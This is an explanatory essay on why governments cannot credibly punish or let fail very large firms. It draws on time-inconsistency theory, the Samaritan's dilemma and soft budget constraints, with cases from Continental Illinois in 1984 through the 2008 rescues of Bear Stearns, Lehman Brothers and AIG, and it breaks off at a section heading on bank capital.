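# Too Big to Fail and Too Big to Jail: Entities That Cannot Credibly Be Punished

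## What makes an entity impossible to punish

Organisations are called "too big to fail" or "too big to jail" when they handle so much of the public's business that authorities hold back from closing them, convicting them or fining them heavily, because doing so would hurt many people who had no part in the wrong. In January 2013, a Los Angeles check-cashing shop, G&A Check Cashing, received a $962,932 fine and two years' probation for failing to report large cash transactions and to run an effective anti-money-laundering programme. Its manager received five years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Los Angeles Check Cashing Store, Its Head Manager and Compliance Officer Sentenced*. A month earlier, the global bank HSBC had forfeited $1.256 billion in a deal that deferred its prosecution. It also lacked an effective programme, and traffickers had laundered at least $881 million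 in drug money through it, according to the Justice Department's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*.

Enforcers such as prosecutors, bank regulators and agencies that award contracts deter mostly by threat. A threat is credible if the enforcer would still choose to carry it out after the offence. Since no penalty can undo the offence, the enforcer weighs what punishment can still achieve, chiefly deterring others, against its disadvantages. A large part of these may be collateral harm, which is the damage that punishing or closing an entity does to people who did nothing wrong. Employees lose their jobs, depositors wait years for their money, and customers find no other provider. If the harm outweighs the gain, even a conscientious enforcer will let the offender off, and an offender who can foresee this has little to fear.

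*Prosecuting Corporate Crime when Firms Are Too Big to Jail* (Werle, 2019) describes a hypothetical bank whose managers can earn $500 million from an illegal service, with a one-in-ten chance that the government detects and prosecutes the crime. The fine would have to reach $5 billion to cancel the average profit, because a tenth of $5 billion is $500 million. But the managers know that regulators think a fine of $2 billion or more would cripple the bank and endanger the financial system. So although the law may well permit a $5 billion fine, they expect to pay $2 billion at worst. At one-in-ten odds, that is an average cost of $200 million, which leaves the bank $300 million ahead. This calculation assumes that the managers don't fear prison themselves.

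Whether a firm can be punished depends on more than its size. In 2010 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, defined a too-big-to-fail firm as one whose size, complexity and interconnectedness would make its sudden liquidation harmful to the wider system, Courthouse News reported. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, adds "lack of substitutability" in a definition quoted by the Federalist Society, meaning that users cannot quickly and cheaply replace the firm's services with another's. This can matter more than size. Werle notes that when prosecutors considered indicting the accounting firm KPMG over illegal tax shelters, its lawyers argued that the four big auditors were "too few" for one of them to fail.

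### Power that goes unused

A firm can be impossible to punish even when officials are honest. A bribed official, or a "captured" one who has come to serve the industry he oversees, spares a firm for the firm's sake, and replacing him should solve the problem. When officials spare a firm because punishing it would cause too much collateral harm, an honest successor faces the same harm and will probably make the same choice. In practice, the two cases can be hard to tell apart. Werle regards too-big-to-jail status as a political choice with no fixed criteria. He notes that large companies object when regulators list them as systemically important, because the listing brings costs and scrutiny, but then argue in closed-door talks with prosecutors that harsh punishment would devastate the economy. A firm can escape such punishment by persuading an honest prosecutor to accept an inflated forecast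 of harm.

An offender that cannot pay a fine escapes the fine, but the authorities can still bankrupt it without much harm to anyone else. Paying $5 billion would also bankrupt Werle's hypothetical bank, but the government holds back because many others would be ruined along with it.

An entity may also go unpunished because the enforcer lacks the power to act. Foster's *Too Big to Prosecute*, a law review article (2014–15), collects several explanations of this kind for why there were so few cases against large banks after the 2008 crisis: the banks' lawyers outmatched the government's, the schemes were too complex, or the conduct was unethical but not illegal. Some cases may well fit those descriptions, but Foster thinks officials' statements had made clear by 2012 that the main reason was fear of harming the economy.

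Bank supervision offers a better-documented example of unused power. Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank and the seventh largest in the United States, was in visible trouble by the summer of 1982. Paul Volcker, then the Federal Reserve's chairman, advised its directors to change both the management and the lending policy. They refused, telling the regulators that this would be "the end of the bank and you will be to blame", according to *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US agency that insures bank deposits. The regulators could have demanded a dividend cut or the removal of top managers, but did neither. The Federal Reserve could also have refused to lend to the bank, but its general counsel thought the consequences "too severe". According to the same history, though, the damage had probably already been done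 by then.

### Rescue, charge and exclusion

Leniency towards such firms takes three forms, and different officials grant each of them.

Central banks, finance ministries and deposit insurers rescue failing firms. Such a rescue is a form of leniency even when the firm has broken no law, because failure is the market's penalty for recklessness. When a firm fails, its owners lose their stake, its managers lose their jobs, and the lenders who funded its risky bets lose money. A government that steps in with loans or guarantees removes some or all of that penalty.

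Prosecutors can choose to soften a criminal charge against a company. US federal law makes companies easy to charge. According to the Justice Department's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, a company is criminally liable for what its employees do within the scope of their duties and at least partly to benefit it. The company need not have profited, and a policy forbidding the conduct is not necessarily a defence. In 1985 an appeals court upheld a company's conviction for the acts of a subsidiary's employee. The company argued that he had acted only out of personal ambition, but the judges reasoned that his advancement depended on the company's well-being. A firm with tens of thousands of employees will be chargeable for something fairly often, so whether and how it is charged depends largely on the prosecutor's discretion.

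One of the eleven factors that the department's prosecutors weigh is collateral harm to shareholders, pension holders, employees and the public. The department describes two kinds of agreement as a "middle ground" between dropping a case and winning a conviction. In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), prosecutors file charges and later drop them if the company pays, reforms and behaves for a set period. In a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), they file no charges or drop pending ones. Foster objects that only systemic institutions benefit from the collateral-harm factor. On paper, the current guidance applies the factor to every business, so if the objection still holds, it concerns how much weight prosecutors give the factor when the defendant is large.

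Waiving an exclusion is the least visible of the three. A conviction can lead to debarment, which is exclusion from government contracts, or to the loss of a licence the business needs to operate. Officials can decline to impose the exclusion, or prosecutors can choose a charge that does not trigger it. Werle finds that prosecutors choose charges this way for contractors in defence, intelligence, aerospace, energy and logistics. In 2006, after KPMG settled the tax-shelter case, the Justice Department itself decided not to suspend the firm from its contract to audit the department's books.

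A bank that is too big to fail tends to become too big to jail. Werle argues that once a government has rescued a bank, prosecutors cannot credibly threaten it with a penalty that would leave it short of capital or without a licence it needs, because the government would have to rescue it again.

### Continental Illinois and "too big to fail"

"Too big to fail," the older of the two phrases, comes from banking, where the problem arose because of how banks are funded. A bank makes long-term loans with money that it must repay at short notice. Its capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts, is the owners' stake and absorbs losses first. At the end of 1983, Continental's capital was 4.5 percent of its assets, so a fall of that size in the value of those assets would have wiped out the owners' stake, and any further losses would have fallen on the bank's creditors.

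Deposit insurance protects savers up to a limit, which was $100,000 in 1984. If a bank closes, depositors with more than the limit must wait for the liquidation and may lose part of their uninsured money, while those who withdraw early get all of it. A run occurs when many depositors withdraw at once for this reason. It can cause a bank to fail even if its assets still cover its debts, because the bank cannot turn loans into cash fast enough. Contagion is the spread of the trouble to other banks, either because they had money in the failed bank or because their own depositors panic.

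Continental Illinois nearly tripled its commercial lending between 1976 and 1981, and it bought about $1 billion of oil and gas loans from Penn Square, an Oklahoma bank that failed in July 1982. Illinois law barred it from opening branches, so it had few ordinary savers and borrowed in the money markets instead. *Statement on Federal Assistance to Continental Illinois Corporation* (Isaac, 1984), the FDIC chairman's testimony to Congress, put its insured accounts at slightly more than $3 billion and other claims at over $30 billion. Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois* gives a somewhat higher insured share, about 15 percent of liabilities. In May 1984 rumours of bankruptcy set off a run, and the bank lost about 30 percent of its funding in ten days.

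On 17 May the regulators announced $2 billion in temporary capital, a quarter of it from commercial banks, and the FDIC promised to fully protect all depositors and general creditors, regardless of the insurance limit. In July, after failing to find a buyer, the FDIC took over the bank's bad loans, put in another $1 billion and acquired the right to 80 percent of the parent company. The rescue eventually cost the FDIC about $1.1 billion.

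The alternative was to close Continental and pay only the insured depositors. Isaac told Congress that this could have been catastrophic. Almost 2,300 small banks had nearly $6 billion in Continental, and 66 of them had more than their entire capital there. Staff of the House Banking Committee replied that these figures overstated the danger because they left out deposit insurance and the money a liquidation would have recovered. Isaac answered that he had never expected all the banks to fail. He thought they would probably have lost more than $1 billion between them, enough to make some of them fail, and that their funds would have been frozen in the meantime. Later studies of other banks' share prices found "mixed but generally weak evidence" of the feared contagion, according to Federal Reserve History. The question cannot be settled because the closure never happened, but the regulators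 had a few days to decide and believed the danger was real.

Isaac also denied, with some justification, that there had been a bailout, since top managers lost their jobs and shareholders lost nearly everything. For this reason, "too big to liquidate" is the preferred term in the FDIC history, and the R Street Institute calls the episode a bailout of the bank's creditors. The threat against creditors had failed. The FDIC had been trying to make large depositors more careful by letting them take losses, and in 13 bank failures in 1983 and 1984 it had paid uninsured claimants only part of what they were owed. Most of those failures came in March and April 1984, weeks before the experiment ended with full protection for Continental's creditors.

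At hearings that autumn, C. T. Conover, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, conceded that regulators had no way to handle the failure of the largest banks. The press reported him as saying, more bluntly, that the government would not let any of the 11 largest fail. Congressman Stewart McKinney of Connecticut responded that the country had "a new kind of bank", one "called too big to fail". He was probably not the first to use the phrase, according to Marketplace's *The history of too big to fail* (2023), but the hearing made it common.

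Critics at the time complained of moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss, and of unfairness to small banks. According to a House study reported by the Los Angeles Times (1985), investors and creditors would favor a "fail-safe" bank, leaving other banks at a disadvantage in raising money.

### "Too big to jail"

The phrase "too big to jail" spread in the weeks after HSBC's December 2012 settlement. The trade paper American Banker asked in a January 2013 headline whether some banks were "too big to jail", and Rolling Stone used the phrase in February. In March, Attorney General Eric Holder gave critics their best evidence when he told senators that the size of some institutions made them difficult to prosecute. The law professor Brandon Garrett used the phrase as the title of a 2014 book. In 2016, Republican staff of the House Financial Services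 Committee titled their report on the HSBC case *Too Big to Jail*.

Werle extends the term "too big to jail" beyond banks to "any company the government deems too important or powerful to jail". The phrase makes little literal sense, since a company cannot be put in a cell, and it conflates the complaint that prosecutors would not convict the company with the complaint that they would not imprison the people who ran it. Collateral harm is a much weaker excuse for not imprisoning executives. An executive's family suffers when he goes to prison, but his conviction rarely causes layoffs or endangers other firms. Foster quotes the acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, who told Congress in 2013 that collateral consequences "never enter into the equation" in cases against individuals.

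## Why the threat fails when the time comes

A government that takes the best available action at every moment can end up worse off than one that committed to a policy beforehand. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built there, but once houses stand on the plain, the best policy is to protect them with costly dams and levees. If people were sure the government would never build levees, they would live elsewhere. But they know it will protect them once enough of them have moved in, so they build there, and the Army Corps of Engineers then builds the levees.

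Economists call this problem time inconsistency: the best policy to announce beforehand is not the best one to follow afterwards, and others foresee this. Kydland and Prescott need only two periods to prove that it does damage. In the first, people make a choice, x₁, such as whether to build. In the second, the government sets a policy, π₂, such as whether to protect the houses. By then x₁ is fixed, so the government picks whatever π₂ works best for the houses that exist. But people chose x₁ according to the π₂ they expected. A government that could bind itself in advance would therefore take one more effect into account:

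(effect of π₂ on x₁) × (effect of x₁ on social welfare)

A government that waits until the second period to set policy ignores how the policy people expect affects their earlier choices and, through them, welfare. Its policy is the best possible only if people ignore future policy or their earlier choices don't affect welfare. With punishment, the earlier choice (x₁) is the offence and the second-period policy (π₂) is the penalty. By the time the government decides on the penalty, it is too late to prevent the offence.

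The threat can fail even if nobody is foolish or corrupt. Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone agrees on the goal and that officials correctly foresee the effects of their actions, including the distant ones. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even when all households are identical. Nor do people need to predict policy perfectly, since a rough idea of how officials will react is enough. Kydland and Prescott attribute the problem to the lack of a mechanism that would make later officials take account of how expectations of their policy shaped earlier decisions. The idea helped earn them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics, and Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* lists bank regulation, along with monetary and tax policy, as one of the three fields where it has mattered most.

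### The Samaritan's dilemma

Two years before the flood-plain article, the economist James Buchanan had described a similar problem in an essay on charity. In the Samaritan's dilemma, a helper who cannot bear to withhold help encourages the behaviour that makes help necessary. Buchanan described two versions of a game in which a Samaritan decides whether to help and a recipient decides whether to work. In the table, 4 is a player's best outcome and 1 is the worst, with the Samaritan's number first.

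| Samaritan | Recipient | "Active" version | "Passive" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not help | Works | 2, 2 | 4, 2 |
| Does not help | Does not work | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Helps | Works | 4, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Helps | Does not work | 3, 4 | 2, 4 |

In the active version, the Samaritan does better by helping whether the recipient works (4 rather than 2) or not (3 rather than 1). The recipient knows this and stops working, which raises his own outcome from 3 to 4 and lowers the Samaritan's from 4 to 3. The Samaritan could threaten to stop helping, but carrying out the threat would lower the Samaritan's own outcome from 3 to 1.

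In the passive version of the Samaritan's dilemma, the Samaritan would rather keep his money as long as the recipient works. But if the recipient refuses to work, the Samaritan prefers helping him (a payoff of 2) to watching him suffer (a payoff of 1). A recipient who moves first can therefore get his best outcome by refusing to work. A government facing a large bank is usually in the Samaritan's position. It doesn't want to give money to a sound bank, but it will pay to prevent a collapse, and the bank chooses its risks first.

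Buchanan thought the solution was "strategic courage", his term for the willingness to accept a painful outcome now to change how others behave later. According to ProMarket, strategic courage and individual responsibility were central to the essay, which readers often reduce to a point about the bad effects of aid. Buchanan made no assumption about the Samaritan's motives, but *Altruism and Strategic Courage* adds them to the model. In the model, the dilemma arises only if the Samaritan is altruistic and also dislikes helping someone who gives nothing in return. The more altruistic the Samaritan is, the less strategic courage he shows. If the same is true of public officials, those who care most about depositors and employees will make the least believable threats.

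*Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* objects that there may be no dilemma. If the Samaritan is altruistic enough, the outcome is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no change could benefit one player without hurting the other. The table shows this for the active version, where the only outcome the Samaritan prefers to 3, 4 is 4, 3, which is worse for the recipient. But the table has only two players, so it omits the taxpayers and victims who bear much of the loss when a government rescues a reckless bank or spares a criminal company.

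### Firms that cannot run out of money

The Hungarian economist János Kornai saw the same pattern in the state-owned firms of socialist countries, which made losses year after year and never closed. He used the term "soft budget constraint" for the situation in which an organisation expects a funder to cover its losses. *Restrição orçamental «rígida» e «flexível»* (Kornai, 1983), the Portuguese translation of a 1980 article, lists five conditions that together would make a budget constraint perfectly hard: the firm cannot influence prices, it cannot bargain over its taxes, the state gives it no grants, nobody gives it credit, and its owners put in no new money. Under these conditions, a firm whose costs stay above its sales must shrink and eventually go bankrupt.

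Kornai concedes that no real firm meets all five conditions. Banks do lend to ordinary companies, for example, and the constraint stays nearly hard as long as they lend only to borrowers who can repay out of future sales. But softening a single condition can free a firm from the constraint. A firm can survive its losses by passing its costs on to customers, winning a tax exemption, collecting a subsidy, taking a loan it may never repay, or turning to its owners for money. Rescues therefore take many forms, most of them less conspicuous than a bailout, and a government that rules out one can still use the others.

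Kornai found the soft budget constraint syndrome in Hungary, Yugoslavia and China, the first socialist countries to try some decentralisation, and later in capitalist economies too. The syndrome develops once firms build the expectation of rescue into their plans. Kornai (2014) insists in *The Soft Budget Constraint* that a single bailout does not produce it.

### Why a funder pays for a bad project

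Most explanations of the soft budget constraint were political, holding that governments kept bad firms alive because they feared unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that a lender interested only in profit could also end up keeping bad firms alive.

In their model a lender cannot tell good projects from bad ones at the start. Suppose that every project costs 1 to start and that a good one returns 1.6 after a year. A bad one is worthless after a year unless the lender adds another 1, in which case it returns 1.5. A bad project loses 0.5 overall, so a lender who recognised it at the start would turn it down. But a lender who has funded one has already spent the first 1 by the end of the year. He loses 1 if he stops there but only 0.5 if he adds the second 1 and gets 1.5 back, so he adds it.

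The managers who propose projects have no money of their own at stake. Suppose a manager gains 0.2 in perks and reputation from finishing a bad project, but loses 0.2 in wasted effort if the lender shuts it down. She would not propose a bad project if she expected the lender to stop after a year, but she expects him to continue, so she proposes it. If half of all applicants have bad projects, the lender still makes an average profit of 0.05 per application (half of 0.6 minus half of 0.5), so he stays in business and keeps funding both kinds. If managers believed his threat to stop, they would propose only good projects, and he would make 0.6 per application without ever having to carry out the threat.

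A contract clause forbidding a second loan does not make the lender's threat credible, because both sides gain from cancelling the clause at the end of the first year. Legal sanctions may not help either. Dewatripont and Maskin remark in a footnote that one could threaten the managers of bad projects with jail, but the threat may not be very credible if the project needs those managers to finish it.

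Their remedy is to scatter the money among many lenders, so that whoever made the first loan cannot afford the second. This works because a lender who must share the proceeds has less reason to supervise the project. Suppose a bad project, if completed, pays 2.5 when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, and close supervision, which costs the lender 0.5, gives it an 80 percent chance of success. Completing it is then worth 1.5 (0.8 × 2.5 − 0.5) to a single rich lender, as before. A lender with no money left must find a second one, who cannot see how carefully the first has supervised. Even if the second lender trusts in an 80 percent chance, he will want 1.25 out of any success to cover his loan of 1. That leaves the first lender with only half of each success, so he supervises less and the chance of success falls. At 60 percent the second lender must ask for about 1.67, which weakens supervision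 further. At 40 percent he would need the entire 2.5, and the first lender would have no reason to supervise at all. The second lender foresees this and refuses to lend. Bad projects therefore stop after a year, and their managers no longer propose them. Dewatripont and Maskin also note a simpler reason, that several lenders find it harder than one to agree on a rescue.

Dividing the money among small lenders also discourages some excellent projects. Like bad projects, these take two years, and small lenders cannot tell the two apart halfway through, so good managers choose quick, moderately profitable projects instead. The model can settle into either small lenders with short projects or big lenders with long ones. Everyone does better with big lenders when good managers are common enough and long projects are profitable enough. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that this resembles the contrast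 between Anglo-American finance and that of Germany and Japan.

Governments are softer funders than banks. A profit-seeking lender adds the second 1 only if he will get more than 1 back. A government that cares about everyone's welfare also counts the manager's 0.2, so it would continue a project that returns only 0.9. If it also counts the interests of employees and customers, it will continue even worse projects. It can borrow or print the money to do so. The budget constraint hardens when possible rescuers are short of ready money, but owing money to many people does not make a firm easier to punish. The many small banks with money in Continental Illinois made its failure look more dangerous, and the Federal Reserve and the FDIC could still pay for a rescue.

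### When an enforcer will punish

In all of these models the person making the decision compares only what lies ahead. Applied to punishment, this gives a simple rule. An enforcer punishes only if

D + R > H

where D is the direct benefit of the penalty, such as recovering money or removing dangerous managers, R is the reputational benefit of showing other firms that the threat is real, and H is the collateral harm.

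The rule applies to each possible penalty separately, so immunity is often partial. Werle's hypothetical bank could credibly be threatened with a fine of nearly $2 billion but not one of $5 billion, and that limit was enough to make its crime profitable.

A firm can raise H by growing, by tying itself to other firms or by becoming harder to take apart. Growth alone may not protect it. Suppose a bank has a D of 3, an R of 2 and an H of 4, so the enforcer will punish it. If the bank doubles in size and all three numbers double, D + R is 10 and H is 8, so the enforcer will still punish it. But if the bank also borrows heavily from other banks and becomes the only processor of some kind of payment, its failure would bring down firms that had nothing to do with its offences. H might then be 12, and the enforcer would not punish the bank even though its behaviour had not improved. The bank can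 get the same protection by making the same bets as its rivals, so that they would all fail together.

Complexity affects the enforcer's estimate of H, and he bases his decision on that estimate. If a firm has hundreds of subsidiaries that owe one another money, officials with a weekend to act cannot work out who would lose what, so they prudently assume something close to the worst. Continental Illinois was a fairly simple bank, yet its regulators and the staff of a congressional committee disagreed about how many other banks would have failed with it.

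A company that grows raises H, whether it grows because customers like its product or because it wants to avoid punishment. But once managers understand the rule, they have a reason to value size and entanglement even when these bring no business benefit, and to overstate H to officials.

### Trying to make the threat believable

Kydland and Prescott proposed replacing discretion with fixed rules. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives the example of a "no bailout, period" rule for flood victims, and argues that people will not believe anything weaker because they have seen officials relent before. Such a rule works only if it is hard to change. If a legislature can repeal it before the harm arrives, legislators face the same choice between D + R and H that officials did, and they will probably make the same decision. Kornai's list suggests another weakness, since a ban on bailouts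 does not prevent tax relief or easy credit.

Rules are easier to enforce when they govern the earlier choice. Kydland and Prescott mention that a law against building on the flood plain would solve the problem. An official enforcing it faces an empty field or a half-built house, so H is small. Limits on what banks may do while they are healthy follow the same logic, though regulators must still enforce them against firms that may already be large.

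Reputation keeps some promises credible without much help from the law. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy would be to cancel its patent and let everyone use it. Kydland and Prescott observe that few people would seriously propose this, because it would discourage inventors. A government deals with thousands of patents, each a small part of the economy, so it would gain little by breaking its word once and could lose a lot. In terms of the rule, R is large compared with H.

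A reputation for toughness is harder to establish with the largest firms. Their crises are rare, which leaves few occasions to build a reputation or benefit from one, and each crisis does enormous harm. An official who lets a giant firm fail is blamed at once, while most of the benefit goes to his successors. The FDIC dropped its tough policy toward creditors once Continental Illinois was in danger. Its reputation for toughness probably had some effect on the creditors of small banks and very little on those of the biggest. Some observers have read the US government's refusal to rescue the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 as an attempt to establish such a reputation among the largest firms.

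A third possibility is for the government to delegate the decision to an agency that cares more about deterrence than it does, or less about collateral harm. This works if the agency has the last word, but not if somebody else can pay for a rescue. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the first lender refuses to lend more only because he has run out of money and nobody will replace him. If a deposit insurer refuses to save a bank but the finance ministry or the central bank can step in, creditors will count on whichever of them is most willing to pay. Prosecutors have a similar problem when a conviction would make a company lose its licence but another agency can waive the loss.

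Officials have also tried deliberate ambiguity, refusing to say which firms they would rescue, in the hope that uncertain creditors will be careful. In the numerical example, a manager gains 0.2 if the lender continues and loses 0.2 if he stops, so she will stay away as long as she puts the chance of a second loan below one half. Ambiguity can therefore deter, and Kydland and Prescott note that in some games the best strategy is a random one. But the enforcer would have to abide by the result when the random choice was to let a giant collapse, and at that point he would still prefer to rescue it. If he rescues the firm every time, people will notice. They can also estimate H, so ambiguity has the least effect on the largest firms. It may have some effect on middle-sized firms, whose creditors really are unsure, but it also gives those firms a reason to grow until the doubt disappears. The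 Comptroller of the Currency removed much of the ambiguity about American banks with his 1984 remarks about the largest ones.

All four methods try to make the enforcer carry out a punishment he will regret. The alternative is to reduce that regret by lowering H, for instance with laws that let regulators wind down a bank while its essential services continue.

### When rescue is the right choice

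A threat that nobody believes is a problem only if carrying it out would do more good than harm. The St. Louis Fed's rule of "no bailout, period" would also deny help to people who live beside a river that seldom floods and took no unusual risk. A bank can face a run even though its assets cover its debts, and a loan that stops the run may cost the public little or nothing. Kornai, whose work made soft budgets notorious, later studied hospitals, where patients, doctors, directors and politicians all have reasons to overspend and pass the debt upward. But closing a hospital for overspending also ends its patients' treatment there, and Kornai saw harm as well as good in making hospitals keep to their budgets.

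Dewatripont and Maskin's example shows that the disagreement depends on how many bad projects a strict policy would deter. Suppose some projects get stuck after a year through bad luck and others get stuck because their managers counted on a second loan. If the lender always continues, each stuck project loses 0.5. If he never continues, the unlucky ones lose the full 1, but the others never start and lose nothing. The strict policy costs an extra 0.5 for every unlucky project and saves 0.5 for every project it deters. With these numbers, never rescuing is better only if it would deter more than half of the projects that would otherwise get stuck. If it would deter fewer than half, always rescuing loses less, even though it attracts some bad projects.

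Nobody knows that proportion for real banks, and it surely differs from one kind of failure to another. But a lender can rescue a project without rewarding its manager. In the model, managers propose bad projects only because they gain from finishing them. If the lender adds the second 1 but replaces the manager, leaving her worse off than if she had never applied, managers stop proposing bad projects and the unlucky ones still get finished. The FDIC treated the top managers of Continental Illinois roughly this way. Replacing them did not make the bank's creditors more careful, since they got all their money back, and the approach works only if the managers are replaceable.

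## The rescues of 2008

Between March 2008 and January 2009, US officials rescued Bear Stearns, Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, AIG, Citigroup and Bank of America, but let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt. In most of the rescues, shareholders lost heavily while lenders got all their money back, much as at Continental Illinois.

### Bear Stearns, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Bear Stearns was an investment bank with nearly $400 billion in assets. It relied on repos, which are very short-term loans backed by securities, and in March 2008 its lenders stopped renewing them. On 13 March it told the Federal Reserve that it would run out of cash the next day. Officials feared that a sudden default would disrupt the markets for repos, derivatives and mortgage securities and spread to similar firms, according to the Federal Reserve's *Bear Stearns, JPMorgan Chase, and Maiden Lane LLC*.

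The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) lent Bear $12.9 billion to keep it running until the weekend, and was repaid with interest on Monday. By then JPMorgan Chase had agreed to buy Bear, but did not want all of its mortgage assets, so the New York Fed set up a company to buy about $30 billion of them. The New York Fed lent the company about $29 billion, and JPMorgan lent the other $1 billion and agreed to take the first losses.

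Bear's shares had peaked at $171.51 in January 2007. In March 2008 its chairman, who had been chief executive until that January, sold his for $10.84 each. Its lenders were safe because JPMorgan took over its debts, and other lenders noticed. A portfolio manager at the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that savers treated much like a bank account, had lent to Bear until two days before its near-collapse. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he then assumed the government would also save Lehman and the other big investment banks, according to the commission's *Crisis and Panic*.

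Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were shareholder-owned companies, created by Congress, that bore the risk of default on more than $5 trillion of American mortgages. No law obliged the government to repay their debts, but many investors expected it to. On 11 July 2008, PBS's *Paulson* (2008) reported in its headline that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had ruled out a bailout. On 6 September, their regulator took control of both companies. In *Statement on the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Corporations*, President Bush (2008) called them an unacceptable risk to the financial system and the economy. Paulson said in a Treasury Department statement that the government had a responsibility to act because it had created the "ambiguities" about the two firms.

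The Treasury promised to invest up to $100 billion in Freddie Mac and doubled that limit in May 2009, according to the Office of Management and Budget. It made the same promises to Fannie Mae. In return it got preferred shares, which rank ahead of ordinary ones, and the right to buy 79.9 percent of each firm's ordinary shares for almost nothing. The regulator replaced both firms' leaders, and ordinary shareholders lost nearly everything. But the firms kept paying even their subordinated lenders, who are supposed to absorb losses before other lenders, as American Banker's *Government Seizes Fannie, Freddie* reported. Foreign governments were among the main holders of the firms' debt, according to the economist Deborah Lucas in *The financial crisis bailouts* (2019).

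### Lehman Brothers

Lehman Brothers was an investment bank with about $600 billion in assets, one and a half times the size of Bear Stearns. It lost its funding in a run during the week of 8 September. Over the following weekend Barclays, a British bank, nearly bought it, but British regulators would not approve the deal without a shareholder vote, which would have taken a month or two to organise. On Sunday afternoon the New York Fed's general counsel told Lehman's executives that the firm had to file for bankruptcy. It did so at 1:45 on Monday morning, 15 September.

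This time the lenders lost money too. The Reserve Primary Fund had to value its Lehman debt at zero. The Federal Reserve still limited the damage by lending Lehman's New York brokerage $20 billion to $28 billion to keep it running for three more days, until Barclays bought most of it.

In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016), the economist Laurence Ball gives two likely reasons for the decision not to rescue Lehman. The first is that the rescues of Bear, Fannie and Freddie had infuriated both parties. On 11 September Paulson told his colleagues, "I'm being called Mr. Bailout. I can't do it again." The second is that officials hoped the damage would be limited, since investors had had six months since Bear's collapse to protect themselves. Some also thought a failure would teach investors a lesson. At a Federal Reserve meeting on 16 September, three regional presidents praised the decision,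 and one of them, Thomas Hoenig, said the market had been "beginning to play the Treasury and us".

Bernanke has since said that officials never doubted Lehman's collapse would be a catastrophe. Ball finds little sign of that certainty in records from the time. If he is right, officials carried out the threat partly because they underestimated the collateral harm.

### Whether the Federal Reserve could have saved Lehman

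Bernanke and his colleagues say they had no choice but to let Lehman fail. The law let the Federal Reserve lend to an investment bank in an emergency, but only if the loan was "secured to the satisfaction" of the regional Reserve Bank making it. Bernanke told the inquiry in 2010 that Lehman had too little collateral for the Fed to save it legally. If so, Lehman's failure is weak evidence of whether officials were willing to let a giant firm fail.

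Ball argues that Lehman had plenty of collateral. By his estimate, its assets and debts were each worth about $570 billion, and $115 billion of the debts were unsecured and not due for at least a year. Even if every other lender had demanded repayment at once, Lehman would have needed $455 billion and could have pledged $570 billion of assets. But he thinks it would have needed about $88 billion to stay open for some weeks or months. It had at least $131 billion of assets that the Federal Reserve already accepted as security in its lending programme for investment banks.

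Lehman could not use most of those assets because the Federal Reserve let only its New York brokerage borrow through the programme, and only against assets the brokerage had held on the previous Friday. The Fed refused loans to the London brokerage, whose default would bring down the parent company. A week later, the Fed began allowing the London arms of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch to borrow.

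The official explanation, that Lehman lacked sufficient collateral, also came late. On 23 September Bernanke told Congress that officials had declined to commit public money because investors had had time to take precautions. On 7 October he first blamed a lack of collateral, and he later said he regretted his earlier testimony. When the inquiry asked him how large the shortfall had been, he gave no figure. The New York Fed's general counsel testified that a loan to Lehman's parent company "was never seriously considered".

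Ball's calculation depends on what Lehman's assets were worth, and people who had examined them disagreed. Ken Lewis, the chief executive of Bank of America, had considered buying the firm and thought its assets badly overvalued, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. But in Ball's worst case, the collateral would have run short only if the assets were worth at least a fifth less than he estimated. Ball calls the $88 billion figure speculative, and nobody can know whether Lehman would have survived for long. Still, the evidence favours his view that the Federal Reserve could have lent to Lehman. Two days later, the Federal Reserve lent to AIG against collateral that included shares in private insurance companies, which were much harder to value.

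### The reversal on AIG

American International Group (AIG) was a huge insurer that had also used derivatives to guarantee other firms against losses. On Monday, hours after Lehman's bankruptcy, Paulson told reporters that the talks about AIG in New York had "nothing to do with any bridge loan from the government", but he agreed to one the next day.

By then Paulson had seen some of the damage. Share prices fell sharply on Monday, and that evening he heard that General Electric was having trouble selling commercial paper, the short-term debt that large companies use to pay wages and other immediate bills. On Tuesday morning he learned that the administrator of Lehman's London business had seized its customers' assets. Timothy Geithner, the president of the New York Fed, had received a staff analysis at 3:16 a.m. suggesting that AIG's failure would do more damage than Lehman's, partly because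 of AIG's derivatives. Geithner had known very little about AIG before that weekend because the Federal Reserve did not supervise it.

On Tuesday evening the Federal Reserve (2008) announced a loan to AIG of up to $85 billion, warning that a disorderly failure could further weaken fragile markets. The two-year loan gave the government a 79.9 percent stake, according to the New York Fed (2008). The government could also remove AIG's senior managers, PBS (2008) reported. Shareholders thus lost most of their company, while AIG kept paying its creditors and trading partners. By December the Federal Reserve had committed up to $112.5 billion to lending to AIG or buying assets from it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008).

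The panic continued all week. The Reserve Primary Fund announced after Tuesday's close that it could no longer pay investors a full dollar per share. Investors then pulled out of other money market funds, including ones that held no Lehman debt, because they feared others would withdraw first. On Friday the Treasury offered to guarantee the funds.

Lehman's bankruptcy proved that the government would let a large firm fail, which could have made later threats to let firms fail more believable. But it also showed officials how much harm such a failure could do, and it probably made rescues politically easier. Bernanke later wrote that Congress would never have approved a general rescue fund if no large firm had failed.

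### Capital for the banks

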